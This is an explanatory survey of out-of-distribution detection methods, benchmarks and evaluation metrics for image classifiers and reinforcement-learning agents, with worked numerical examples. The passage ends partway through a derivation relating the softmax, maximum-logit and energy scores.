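# Out-of-distribution detection for classifiers and sensor data, and its use as a baseline in reinforcement learning

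## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and why reinforcement learning borrows its baselines

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Most models are built on the assumption that it does. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption, meaning that inputs in use are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. When the assumption fails, the model's behaviour may not show it, because the model returns an answer to every input. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution (OOD).

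Researchers developed most out-of-distribution detection methods for image classifiers. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, later adopted many of them, often as simple baselines that a new detector has to beat. A method built for single photographs may not carry over to a stream of observations that the program's own actions help to produce.

### Inside a classifier

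Take a classifier for road signs with three classes: stop, yield and speed limit. Its input is an image, which to the network is an array of pixel values. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list in a late layer, usually the last before the output, holds the input's features, and after training, images of one class tend to have similar features. A final step turns the features into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

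$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. Suppose a clear photograph of a stop sign produces the logits 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the probabilities are 0.936 for stop, 0.047 for yield and 0.017 for speed limit.

The probabilities of the three classes sum to one whatever the image shows. The classifier has no output for "none of these", so it divides the probability among stop, yield and speed limit even for a photograph of a cow. Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead in the logits becomes near-certainty in the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Their paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, is the source of the field's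 standard baseline.

### A score and a threshold

A detector adds a score function and a threshold $\tau$ to the classifier. The function $s(x)$ gives each input $x$ a number, the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm if $s(x) > \tau$. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) formulates the problem as the search for a score function and a threshold-based detector. Some papers score normality instead, so a low number triggers the alarm. Flipping the sign converts one convention to the other. Below, a higher score always means a more anomalous input.

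After an alarm, the system can refuse to answer or pass the input to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject a selfie rather than label it as the most similar dish.

Most methods fall into four families, which differ in what the score measures. Output scores use the logits or the probabilities, which tend to favor one class less strongly on unfamiliar inputs. Feature scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Density and reconstruction scores use a model of the inputs themselves and rise when that model gives an input a low probability density or reproduces it badly. Disagreement scores measure the spread of predictions among several separately trained models, which usually agree where they had plenty of training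 data.

Choosing the threshold is a trade-off, because a low one catches more OOD inputs but also flags more ordinary ones. The two usual measures are therefore AUROC, which summarises performance over all thresholds, and FPR95, which gives the false alarm rate at one particular threshold.

### The ambiguous sign, the foggy sign and the billboard

The simplest output score is one minus the largest probability. Here it is for four images, with invented logits and the threshold at 0.3:

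| Image | Logits (stop, yield, speed limit) | Largest probability | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 0.064 | no |
| Ambiguous sign, worn and half hidden | 3, 2.8, 0 | 0.535 | 0.465 | yes |
| Stop sign in fog | 2.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.629 | 0.371 | yes |
| Billboard | 4, 1, 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.074 | no |

The detector rejects two road signs and accepts the billboard. The numbers were chosen to show this failure, which isn't typical. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD examples tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ones, which is why the score works. The last three rows show different kinds of problem, and how good a detector is depends on which kind it is meant to catch.

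Suppose the ambiguous sign is a yield sign, and worn, half-hidden signs were common in the training data. The classifier's answer, "stop", is then an ordinary mistake on an in-distribution input. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat predicting such mistakes and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems, though they use the same probability for both. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the test and training distributions are identical, because the finite training set contained too few of them.

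The foggy stop sign is an example of covariate shift. If the training photographs all came from clear days, fog changes the distribution of images, $p(x)$, but not the right label for any given image, $p(y \mid x)$, so the sign is still a stop sign. The billboard is an example of semantic shift because it belongs to no class that the network trained on. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can differ from the training data in either way or both, as a billboard in fog would.

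These definitions are not fully settled. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift by an unchanged $P(Y \mid X)$, as above, while Yang and colleagues require an unchanged $P(Y)$, the proportions of the labels. If the camera moves from a city to a motorway, where speed-limit signs are much more common, each image keeps its one correct label, so this is covariate shift under the first definition. But the label proportions have changed, so it isn't under the second. Sinha and colleagues say that the field has no generally agreed definition of what makes data OOD.

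Most work on image classifiers would count the alarm on the foggy sign as false. According to Yang and colleagues, mainstream OOD detection looks for semantic shift, and a classifier should handle covariate shift itself. They also suggest a more flexible criterion, that a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The foggy-sign alarm is still a mistake under this criterion, but a medical classifier would be right to flag a comparable covariate shift, since the stakes may justify rejecting anything unlike the training data. They put many reinforcement-learning tasks, such as game playing, in this conservative group, arguing that nobody designed those models to transfer to another environment. The argument suits a game-playing program better than a delivery drone, whose makers presumably want it to fly in fog.

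The same score on the same image can therefore count as an error in one benchmark and a success in another. Existing detectors also fail to separate the two shifts. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), methods intended to find new classes rely heavily on covariate shift. This works on far-OOD data, which hardly resemble the training set, because the new classes there also look different. It works much worse when the test includes both near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training set, and familiar classes under changed conditions.

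### When the model acts

In reinforcement learning, the model is part of an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation that shows all or part of the environment's current state. The agent's policy, here a neural network, maps the observation to an action. The environment then moves to a next state and returns a reward. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. A transition consists of the state, the action and the next state from one step. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its sequence of transitions is a trajectory.

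A common test environment is LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses it to compare detectors. Each observation consists of eight numbers: the lander's position and velocity in two dimensions, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and two flags that record whether each leg is touching the ground. At each step, the agent can fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing. The detector returns one score per step, so a 500-step episode yields 500 scores, whereas a detector for an image classifier returns one score per image.

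The deeper difference is that an agent's actions help determine what it observes next. If the policy fires the wrong engine, the lander tilts, and the next observation reflects that tilt. Mislabelling one road sign, by contrast, doesn't affect the classifier's next photograph.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how much this can matter for a policy that learns by copying an expert. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visits, and its errors don't affect later inputs, the expected number of mistakes in an episode of $T$ steps is $T\epsilon$. When errors do affect later inputs, the expected number can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$, because the policy has $T$ chances to slip, each with probability $\epsilon$, and one slip can lead it into states the expert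 never visited, where it errs on every remaining step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the expected number of mistakes per episode is 0.5 in the first case and up to 25 in the second. The larger figure is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues note that some problems do show quadratic growth.

An agent can leave its training distribution through its own actions, even when nothing is wrong with its sensors or environment. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose models of other aircraft come from slow, cautious flights. If the drone relies on those models to fly aggressively, it gets into situations they don't cover.

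A reinforcement learning agent's observations also depend on one another over time. A self-driving car's vision model is trained on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but a single trip usually has one kind of weather, so even an uneventful drive looks unlike the training set as a whole. Faults also persist. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which produces a long run of readings with the same systematic error. Because these readings share an error, they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent readings would. Other faults leave each observation looking normal and change only how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

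Rejecting an input is also harder in reinforcement learning. A photo service can decline to label a picture, but a robot has to act at every step, even after an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues mention a car that responds by parking at the roadside. Sinha and colleagues have their drone land, and add that someone must first make sure it won't land on a busy road.

### Borrowed baselines

A baseline is a simple method that a more elaborate one has to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered their detector as a baseline and hoped that later research would surpass it. Suppose a specialised detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one 95% of the time, and a score computed in two lines of code does so 94% of the time on the same data. The specialised detector then adds little. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image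 statistics was nearly perfect at detecting covariate shift. An elaborate detector that catches foggy images may therefore be no better than a simple one, and researchers have to compare the two to find out.

Reinforcement learning had few simple methods of its own to fill this role. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports no known application of the classifier methods to value-based reinforcement learning. In that setting, a network learns to estimate future reward from targets that keep changing during training. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that most OOD methods were still aimed at image classification, and they borrowed three techniques for estimating a network's uncertainty to use in their tests. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in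 *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector for agents that play Atari games. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the shortage of such work to the extra complexity of sequential decisions.

A borrowed method can change while keeping its name. Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far a point lies from a mean in units of the data's spread. In the standard classifier version, the points are feature vectors, each class has its own mean, and the score is the distance to the nearest one. By their own account, Mittag and colleagues fit a single mean to states or transitions, without classifier features. The number of means alone can change which points look anomalous. If stop signs cluster around −5 on one feature and yield signs around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1, a billboard at 0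 is five standard deviations from either class mean. But if the two classes are pooled, their common mean is 0, so the billboard gets the lowest possible score.

Disagreement also means something different in reinforcement learning. Members of a classifier ensemble disagree about class probabilities. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, who test an agent that balances a pole on a cart, use the spread in the networks' Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward each action will bring. OOD-RL-Bench uses the spread in predictions of the next state. These quantities can respond to quite different faults. The term "semantic" changes meaning too. Reinforcement-learning data carry no class labels, so Nasvytis and colleagues use it for anomalies that alter the environment's dynamics, such as a change in gravity.

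A results table that lists "Mahalanobis" or "ensemble" therefore doesn't identify which baseline a new detector has beaten. Sometimes the best-known baseline, Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax probability, is missing. None of the eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench uses a softmax probability, so a new method could outperform all eight without being compared with it.

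## Choosing test data and measures

Even when a results table identifies the exact baseline, its result depends on which inputs the researchers counted as out-of-distribution and how they summarized the scores in one number. Either choice can reverse the ranking of two detectors.

Testing a detector for single inputs requires two sets of inputs that the model didn't see in training. One comes from the training distribution and is usually the dataset's test split. The other is the OOD set, and most researchers use another public dataset whose classes are missing from the training data. The detector scores every input in both sets, and a measure summarises how well the scores separate the sets.

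### Ranking seven images

Here are seven test images for the road-sign classifier, again with invented scores:

| Image | Set | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | in-distribution | 0.06 |
| Clear yield sign | in-distribution | 0.10 |
| Clear speed-limit sign | in-distribution | 0.20 |
| Worn yield sign | in-distribution | 0.47 |
| Billboard | OOD | 0.07 |
| Cow | OOD | 0.30 |
| Shop sign | OOD | 0.47 |

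AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{OOD}} > s_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{OOD}} = s_{\text{ID}})$$

Three OOD images and four road signs make 12 pairs. The billboard outscores only the clear stop sign, for 1 point. The cow outscores three signs, for 3 points. The shop sign outscores the same three and ties with the worn yield sign, which adds half a point, for 3.5. The total is 7.5 out of 12, so the AUROC is 0.625. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7 is poor.

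AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector flags the cow, the shop sign and the worn yield sign. That is two of the three OOD images, a true-positive rate of 0.67, and one of the four in-distribution images, a false-positive rate of 0.25. Other thresholds give the other points on the curve. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all seven would leave it at 0.625.

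AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate, and precision, which replaces the false-positive rate, is the share of alarms that are right. At the same threshold, two out of three alarms are right, so precision is 2/3. A random detector has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set, but its AUPR roughly equals the share of positive inputs, here 3/7 or 0.43 if OOD is the positive class. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the share of OOD inputs and which class is positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program to label parts of speech in newspaper text and used tweets as OOD data. The AUROC was 80%. With newspaper words as positives, the AUPR was 98%, compared with 92% for a random detector. With tweets as positives, it was 41%, compared with 7.7%.

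### When anomalies are rare

Benchmarks tend to contain many OOD inputs, but a working system may see far fewer. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the most widely shared benchmark for image classifiers, pairs 45,000 normal photographs with several OOD sets, one of which has 49,000 images.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it raises 95 true alarms and 990 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are right. If half of the inputs were OOD, it would raise 4,750 true alarms and 500 false ones, and 90% would be right. For even half of its alarms to be right when 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of normal inputs.

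AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, because each comparison takes one anomalous input and one normal input, however large the two sets are. AUPR depends on how rare anomalies are in the test set, so an AUPR from a benchmark in which half the inputs are anomalous does not show how well a detector will perform in a system where one input in a hundred is.

### The two meanings of FPR95

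FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Both rates depend on which class counts as positive.

If in-distribution is positive, the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs through, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. If OOD is positive, the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that cause false alarms.

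FPR95 can differ widely depending on which class is treated as positive. Suppose the scores of 100 normal images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, while 80 of 100 OOD images score 0.8 and the other 20 score 0.1. With in-distribution as positive, a threshold of 0.285 accepts 95 normal images and misses those 20 OOD images, so FPR95 is 20%. With OOD as positive, the threshold must drop just below 0.1 to catch 95 OOD images. The detector then flags about two-thirds of the normal images, so FPR95 is 67%. The AUROC is 0.87 under both conventions, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score doesn't change any pairwise comparison.

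Most image papers count in-distribution as positive, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026). Zhang and colleagues, however, count OOD as positive. *AOE* (2026) follows their protocol but defines FPR95 with in-distribution as positive, so FPR95 can mean different things even on the same benchmark. Some reinforcement-learning papers count the anomaly as positive, and their false-alarm rates aren't comparable with the miss rates in most image papers, though anyone with the raw scores can compute both.

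FPR95 and AUROC can also rank systems differently. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) applies the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel, to several networks trained on photographs. On near-OOD data, Swin-T has a slightly higher AUROC than the older ResNet-50 (76.8% against 76.0%) but a worse FPR95 (71.1% against 65.7%). AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the few hardest inputs at one end of the ranking.

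### How near is near?

OpenOOD v1.5 reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, and the ranking of detectors can differ between the two. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the MSP baseline reaches 76.0% AUROC on near-OOD data and 85.2% on far-OOD data. ViM, which combines the logits with information from the features, reaches 72.1% and 92.7%. A paper that tested only on far-OOD data would therefore report a 7.5-point improvement over the baseline and miss the 3.9-point loss on near-OOD data. According to Zhang and colleagues, most OOD datasets in the literature belong to the far group.

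For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues split the OOD data by content. They counted other photographs of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. They couldn't do this for ImageNet, because its thousand classes cover so much that it is unclear what would be distant from them. Instead, they put the OOD sets on which existing detectors did poorly in the near group, so it is unsurprising that near-OOD data are harder on ImageNet. A split by content doesn't guarantee that near-OOD data will be harder. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, MSP does slightly better on the near group than on the far one (80.3% against 77.8%).

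In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sort OOD datasets into near, mid and far by measurement rather than judgement. They pass the training set and each OOD set through CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, measure the distance between the resulting vectors in four ways, and group the OOD sets with a clustering algorithm. A dataset's group depends on the training set, so SVHN, a set of digit images, is mid for classifiers trained on CIFAR and far for one trained on Tiny ImageNet.

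The same holds for text. Hendrycks and Gimpel's part-of-speech tagger separated newspaper words from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style.

Some OOD sets are far from the training data for a trivial reason. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular ones, resized versions of other collections, because the images contain obvious artefacts. A detector can score well on such data by recognising traces of the resizing. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) still resizes its images carefully to avoid revealing which ones are OOD. The equivalent in a simulator would be an anomaly that also changes the number format or range of an observation.

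### OOD sets with normal objects in them

An OOD set can also contain objects from the training classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet for objects from its 1,000 training classes. They found them in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. Only two sets were nearly free of them, OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a selection of plants from iNaturalist (2.5%).

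Some of the overlap comes from the labels. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". The rest comes from objects that happen to appear in the images. For example, images in the Textures class "striped" often show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class.

OOD test images that contain in-distribution objects penalise good models. One test image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but there are oranges in the background, and orange is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark recorded a failure to detect OOD data. A weaker network classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence and was credited with a detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the FPR95 of a Mahalanobis detector improved by 33.2 points and that of MSP by 25.6, so the contamination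 had hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

Even a perfect detector would score poorly on Places, because it would correctly treat the contaminated images as normal. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, it would also accept 95% of the 59.5% of Places images that are contaminated, giving an FPR95 of about 57%. Its AUROC couldn't exceed roughly 0.70, because the contaminated images would rank no higher than the normal ones on average. For SSB-hard, the highest possible AUROC is about 0.79. OpenOOD v1.5 uses a 980-class version of SSB-hard as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. If that version is about as contaminated as the sample, part of the apparent difficulty of near-OOD detection is due to labelling error.

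The other near-OOD set is NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built to solve this problem. It holds 5,879 images in 64 classes. The three researchers inspected every image themselves and removed any that were ambiguous or showed even part of an ImageNet object. They also checked class definitions, keeping the northern elephant seal because it isn't a sea lion but excluding the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has a class for orangutans. On this cleaner set, many detectors failed to improve consistently on MSP. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images.

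Bitterwolf and colleagues also supply synthetic images meant to imitate problems such as a camera failure. Surprisingly many detectors struggled with these supposedly easy inputs, particularly some that did well on natural photographs. These images are the more relevant test for a robot with a broken camera, and a high score on photographs of unknown animals is little evidence that a detector will do well on them.

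### Tuning on the answers

Many detectors have constants that someone must choose, such as a temperature that divides the logits. If researchers choose the value that works best on the test data, the result overstates the detector's performance. Zhang and colleagues found this in several well-known early papers, so they set aside OOD images for tuning whose classes don't occur in the OOD test sets. The first version of OpenOOD had a related fault. Some detectors train on example outliers, and the classes of those outliers overlapped with the OOD test classes, which turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.

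Holding back individual images isn't enough, because a detector can learn to recognise a particular OOD dataset instead of unfamiliar input in general. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Dataset identity, not novelty*. They split each OOD dataset in half. In the usual protocol, they fitted a detector on one half and tested it on the other. In the stricter protocol, they fitted it on the other OOD datasets and tested it on the one left out. They call the difference in AUROC the inflation, and averaged it over 11 networks for ImageNet and 6 for CIFAR-100.

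On CIFAR-100, a linear detector fitted to the network's features scored 94.5% in the usual protocol but 74.7% in the stricter one, which tests on a new kind of OOD data. A formula with nothing to tune scored 80.8%, so the fitted detector looked about 14 points better in the usual protocol but was 6 points worse in the stricter one. On ImageNet, the fitted detector's score fell less, from 98.9% to 91.7%, and it kept some of its advantage.

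Lee and Kang found that the usual practice of tuning a single constant on a designated validation dataset did not inflate scores on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Tuning the same constant on the test dataset inflated scores by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. These amounts are small, but papers often claim improvements of that size.

Leaving a baseline untuned would put it at an unfair disadvantage. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) searches for new settings on every benchmark because researchers developed and tuned most detectors on natural photographs. A borrowed baseline also needs new settings when its inputs are joint angles or velocities. The anomalies used for tuning should differ in kind from those in the test. For example, a researcher might tune on added sensor noise and test on a frozen sensor.

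### Should fog raise an alarm?

If we add the foggy stop sign, which scores 0.37, to the seven images above, the same detector's AUROC depends on whether fog counts as normal. If it does, there are 15 pairs and the AUROC falls from 0.625 to 0.57. If fog counts as an anomaly, there are 16 pairs and the AUROC rises to 0.66.

OpenOOD v1.5 includes a full-spectrum test, which counts images of the familiar classes as normal even when they differ from the training images. It adds three kinds of images of those classes to the in-distribution test set: photographs with corruptions such as fog, drawings and other changed styles, and newly collected photographs. Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet then drops by more than 10 points for most detectors. MSP falls from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which trains the classifier with classes arranged in groups, falls only from 72.9% to 66.2%, which puts it ahead of MSP.

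Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept these images, since a person would still call a blurry dog a dog. For a policy, whether the detector should accept blurred observations depends on how well the policy performs on them, which its designers can measure by recording the reward. If the reward collapses, the detector should flag these observations, but a full-spectrum score favours detectors that accept them.

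### OpenOOD v1.5 and its successors

Before OpenOOD, papers chose their own datasets, so comparisons across papers meant little. OpenOOD version 1.5 supports about 40 methods on four standard benchmarks, two built on CIFAR and two on ImageNet. For all but the largest benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and averaged the results. The selected results below show AUROC in per cent for five detectors that work on an already trained classifier, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

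| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH (prunes and rescales features) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best in every test. ASH is the worst of the five on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance does fairly well on CIFAR-10 but is close to guessing on near-OOD data for ImageNet. On that same near-OOD data, ASH, published in 2023, beats the 2016 baseline by about two points. Training the classifier with a data-augmentation method called AugMix helped more, raising ASH to 82.2%.

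These figures date from 2023, but the benchmark is still in use, and *Don't Replace, Complement* reports the same AUROC for MSP on ResNet-50. Researchers have since run comparisons to find out why the rankings are so unstable. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the network design and training data fixed and varied only the training procedure. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, using eight OOD sets that ranged from NINCO to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

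Averaged over detectors, OOD detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original training recipe. Above that level, it got slightly worse as accuracy rose, although many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier also makes a better OOD detector. The decline is weak on average (a rank correlation of −0.08), but pronounced for some detectors, including ReAct, and absent for others. Krumpl and colleagues link it to training techniques, such as blending pairs of images, that compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits. They think many detectors have in effect been designed around one standard training recipe. If so, a policy network trained by reinforcement learning is trained under very different conditions from those that produced the published rankings.

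Krumpl and colleagues also compute separate AUROCs for the in-distribution images the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. If the classifier misreads only the worn yield sign in the seven-image example, the AUROC is 0.78 against the three correctly read signs and 0.17 against the worn one. A detector with such a gap mostly finds images that the classifier is unsure about, whether or not they are OOD.

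Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier question the search for a single best detector. They rank detectors over many combinations of dataset and training method and report groups whose members are statistically indistinguishable from the best. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes lead on near-OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the features catch up as the shift grows. A different group leads with fine-tuned vision transformers. Which detectors lead is partly predictable. Using eight measurements of how tightly a classifier's features cluster by class, and no OOD data, their predictor could shortlist detectors for a network design it had not seen. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55 to 80%. However, the measurements need class labels, which most policies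 don't have.

### Sounds and sensor streams

All of these comparisons use photographs, but the protocol works for any input that gets a score. Hendrycks and Gimpel applied it to speech in 2016. Their network takes sound in 25-millisecond frames and predicts a sequence of phones, the basic units of speech sound. It outputs "blank" for most frames, with brief spikes of probability for actual phones, so the largest probability in one frame can't be interpreted the way it is for a photograph.

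A tester also has to decide whether to count each frame or each whole recording as one test example. Frames from one bad microphone share a single fault, so an AUROC over thousands of them looks more precise than it is. The same choice arises between steps and episodes in reinforcement learning. There, comparing each anomalous step with a clean step at the same time in an episode also keeps differences between early and late steps from distorting the result.

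### What normal data can teach a detector

No benchmark covers every kind of OOD data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a theoretical guarantee is possible. In their setting, an algorithm learns only from labelled in-distribution examples and must then classify normal inputs and reject OOD ones. The problem is learnable if, for every pair of normal and OOD distributions under consideration, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available detector as the number of examples grows. They give a parallel definition with AUROC in place of error.

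If the pairs can be anything, the problem is not learnable. For example, if a sensor's normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10, faults might produce readings between 8 and 10 in one factory and between 0 and 2 in another. If faults are common enough, the best detector flags high readings in the first factory and low readings in the second. The normal data are the same in both, so an algorithm that learns from normal data alone cannot determine which detector to build, however much of that data it has.

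The obstacle here is that faulty and normal readings overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that the problem can be unlearnable even without overlap. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected neural networks, the problem without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, a large enough sample covers nearly all the normal inputs that matter, and the detector can reject the rest. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which gives $256^{3072}$ possible images, far too many for any training set to cover.

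These results concern guarantees over whole families of distributions, so detection may still be learnable over narrower families. Fang and colleagues find conditions for learnability when there are only finitely many normal distributions, or when the distributions have suitably behaved densities. They conclude that detection is learnable when OOD images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style, as in far-OOD tests, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, instead relax the requirement of uniform learnability that one bound on the amount of data hold for every case. If the required amount may vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive.

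The problem of the two factories can't be solved under either definition without knowledge that the normal readings don't contain. An engineer who knows that this model of sensor reads high when it fails can build that into the score. The test set should then contain faults of that kind.

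## Scoring an input by the classifier's outputs

The anomaly scores that need the least computation use numbers the classifier already produces. Four of them serve as baselines for most other detectors: maximum softmax probability (MSP), maximum logit, the energy score and ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks". They are also used on data other than photographs. For example, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes MSP, energy and ODIN in a benchmark on recordings of brain activity.

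| Score | Formula (higher means more anomalous) | Needed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | $-\max_k p_k(x)$ | probabilities |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_k z_k(x)$ | logits |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$ | logits |
| ODIN | $-\max_k p_k(\tilde{x}; T)$ | two passes through the network, a gradient, and values for $T$ and $\varepsilon$ |

In the last row, $\tilde{x}$ is a slightly altered copy of the input, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the alteration and $T$ is a temperature that divides the logits. Negative MSP ranks inputs in the same order as one minus the largest probability.

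All four methods work on an already trained classifier, and the first three need no stored training data. MSP works even if an outside service returns only probabilities. Maximum logit and energy need the logits, which can't be recovered from the probabilities because many sets of logits give the same ones.

Many papers, including *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025), flip the sign of the energy score so that higher means normal. If a program that compares several scores leaves one with the wrong sign, an AUROC of 92% for that score comes out as 8%.

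### What softmax discards

Two inputs to the three-class road-sign classifier might have logits (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10). Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are the same for both inputs, so both have a largest probability of 0.936 and the same MSP score. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits. It is the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials, which is −4.07 for the first input and −14.07 for the second, so the first looks far more anomalous.

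In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), a classifier of small photographs gave its top class a probability of 1.0 on one of its own test images and 0.99 on a picture of a house number. The energy scores for the two images were −11.19 and −7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score reflects familiarity because training raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum of exponentials, and so lowers the energy score of training images. They also call the score theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, which is too strong. If a network added 10 to every logit of an image, the energy score would change, but the probabilities and the training loss would not. The loss therefore doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, and only experiments can show whether that level is informative for a given network.

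A little algebra shows how the three scores are related. Let $m$ be the largest logit and let

$$r = \log \sum_k e^{z_k - m}$$

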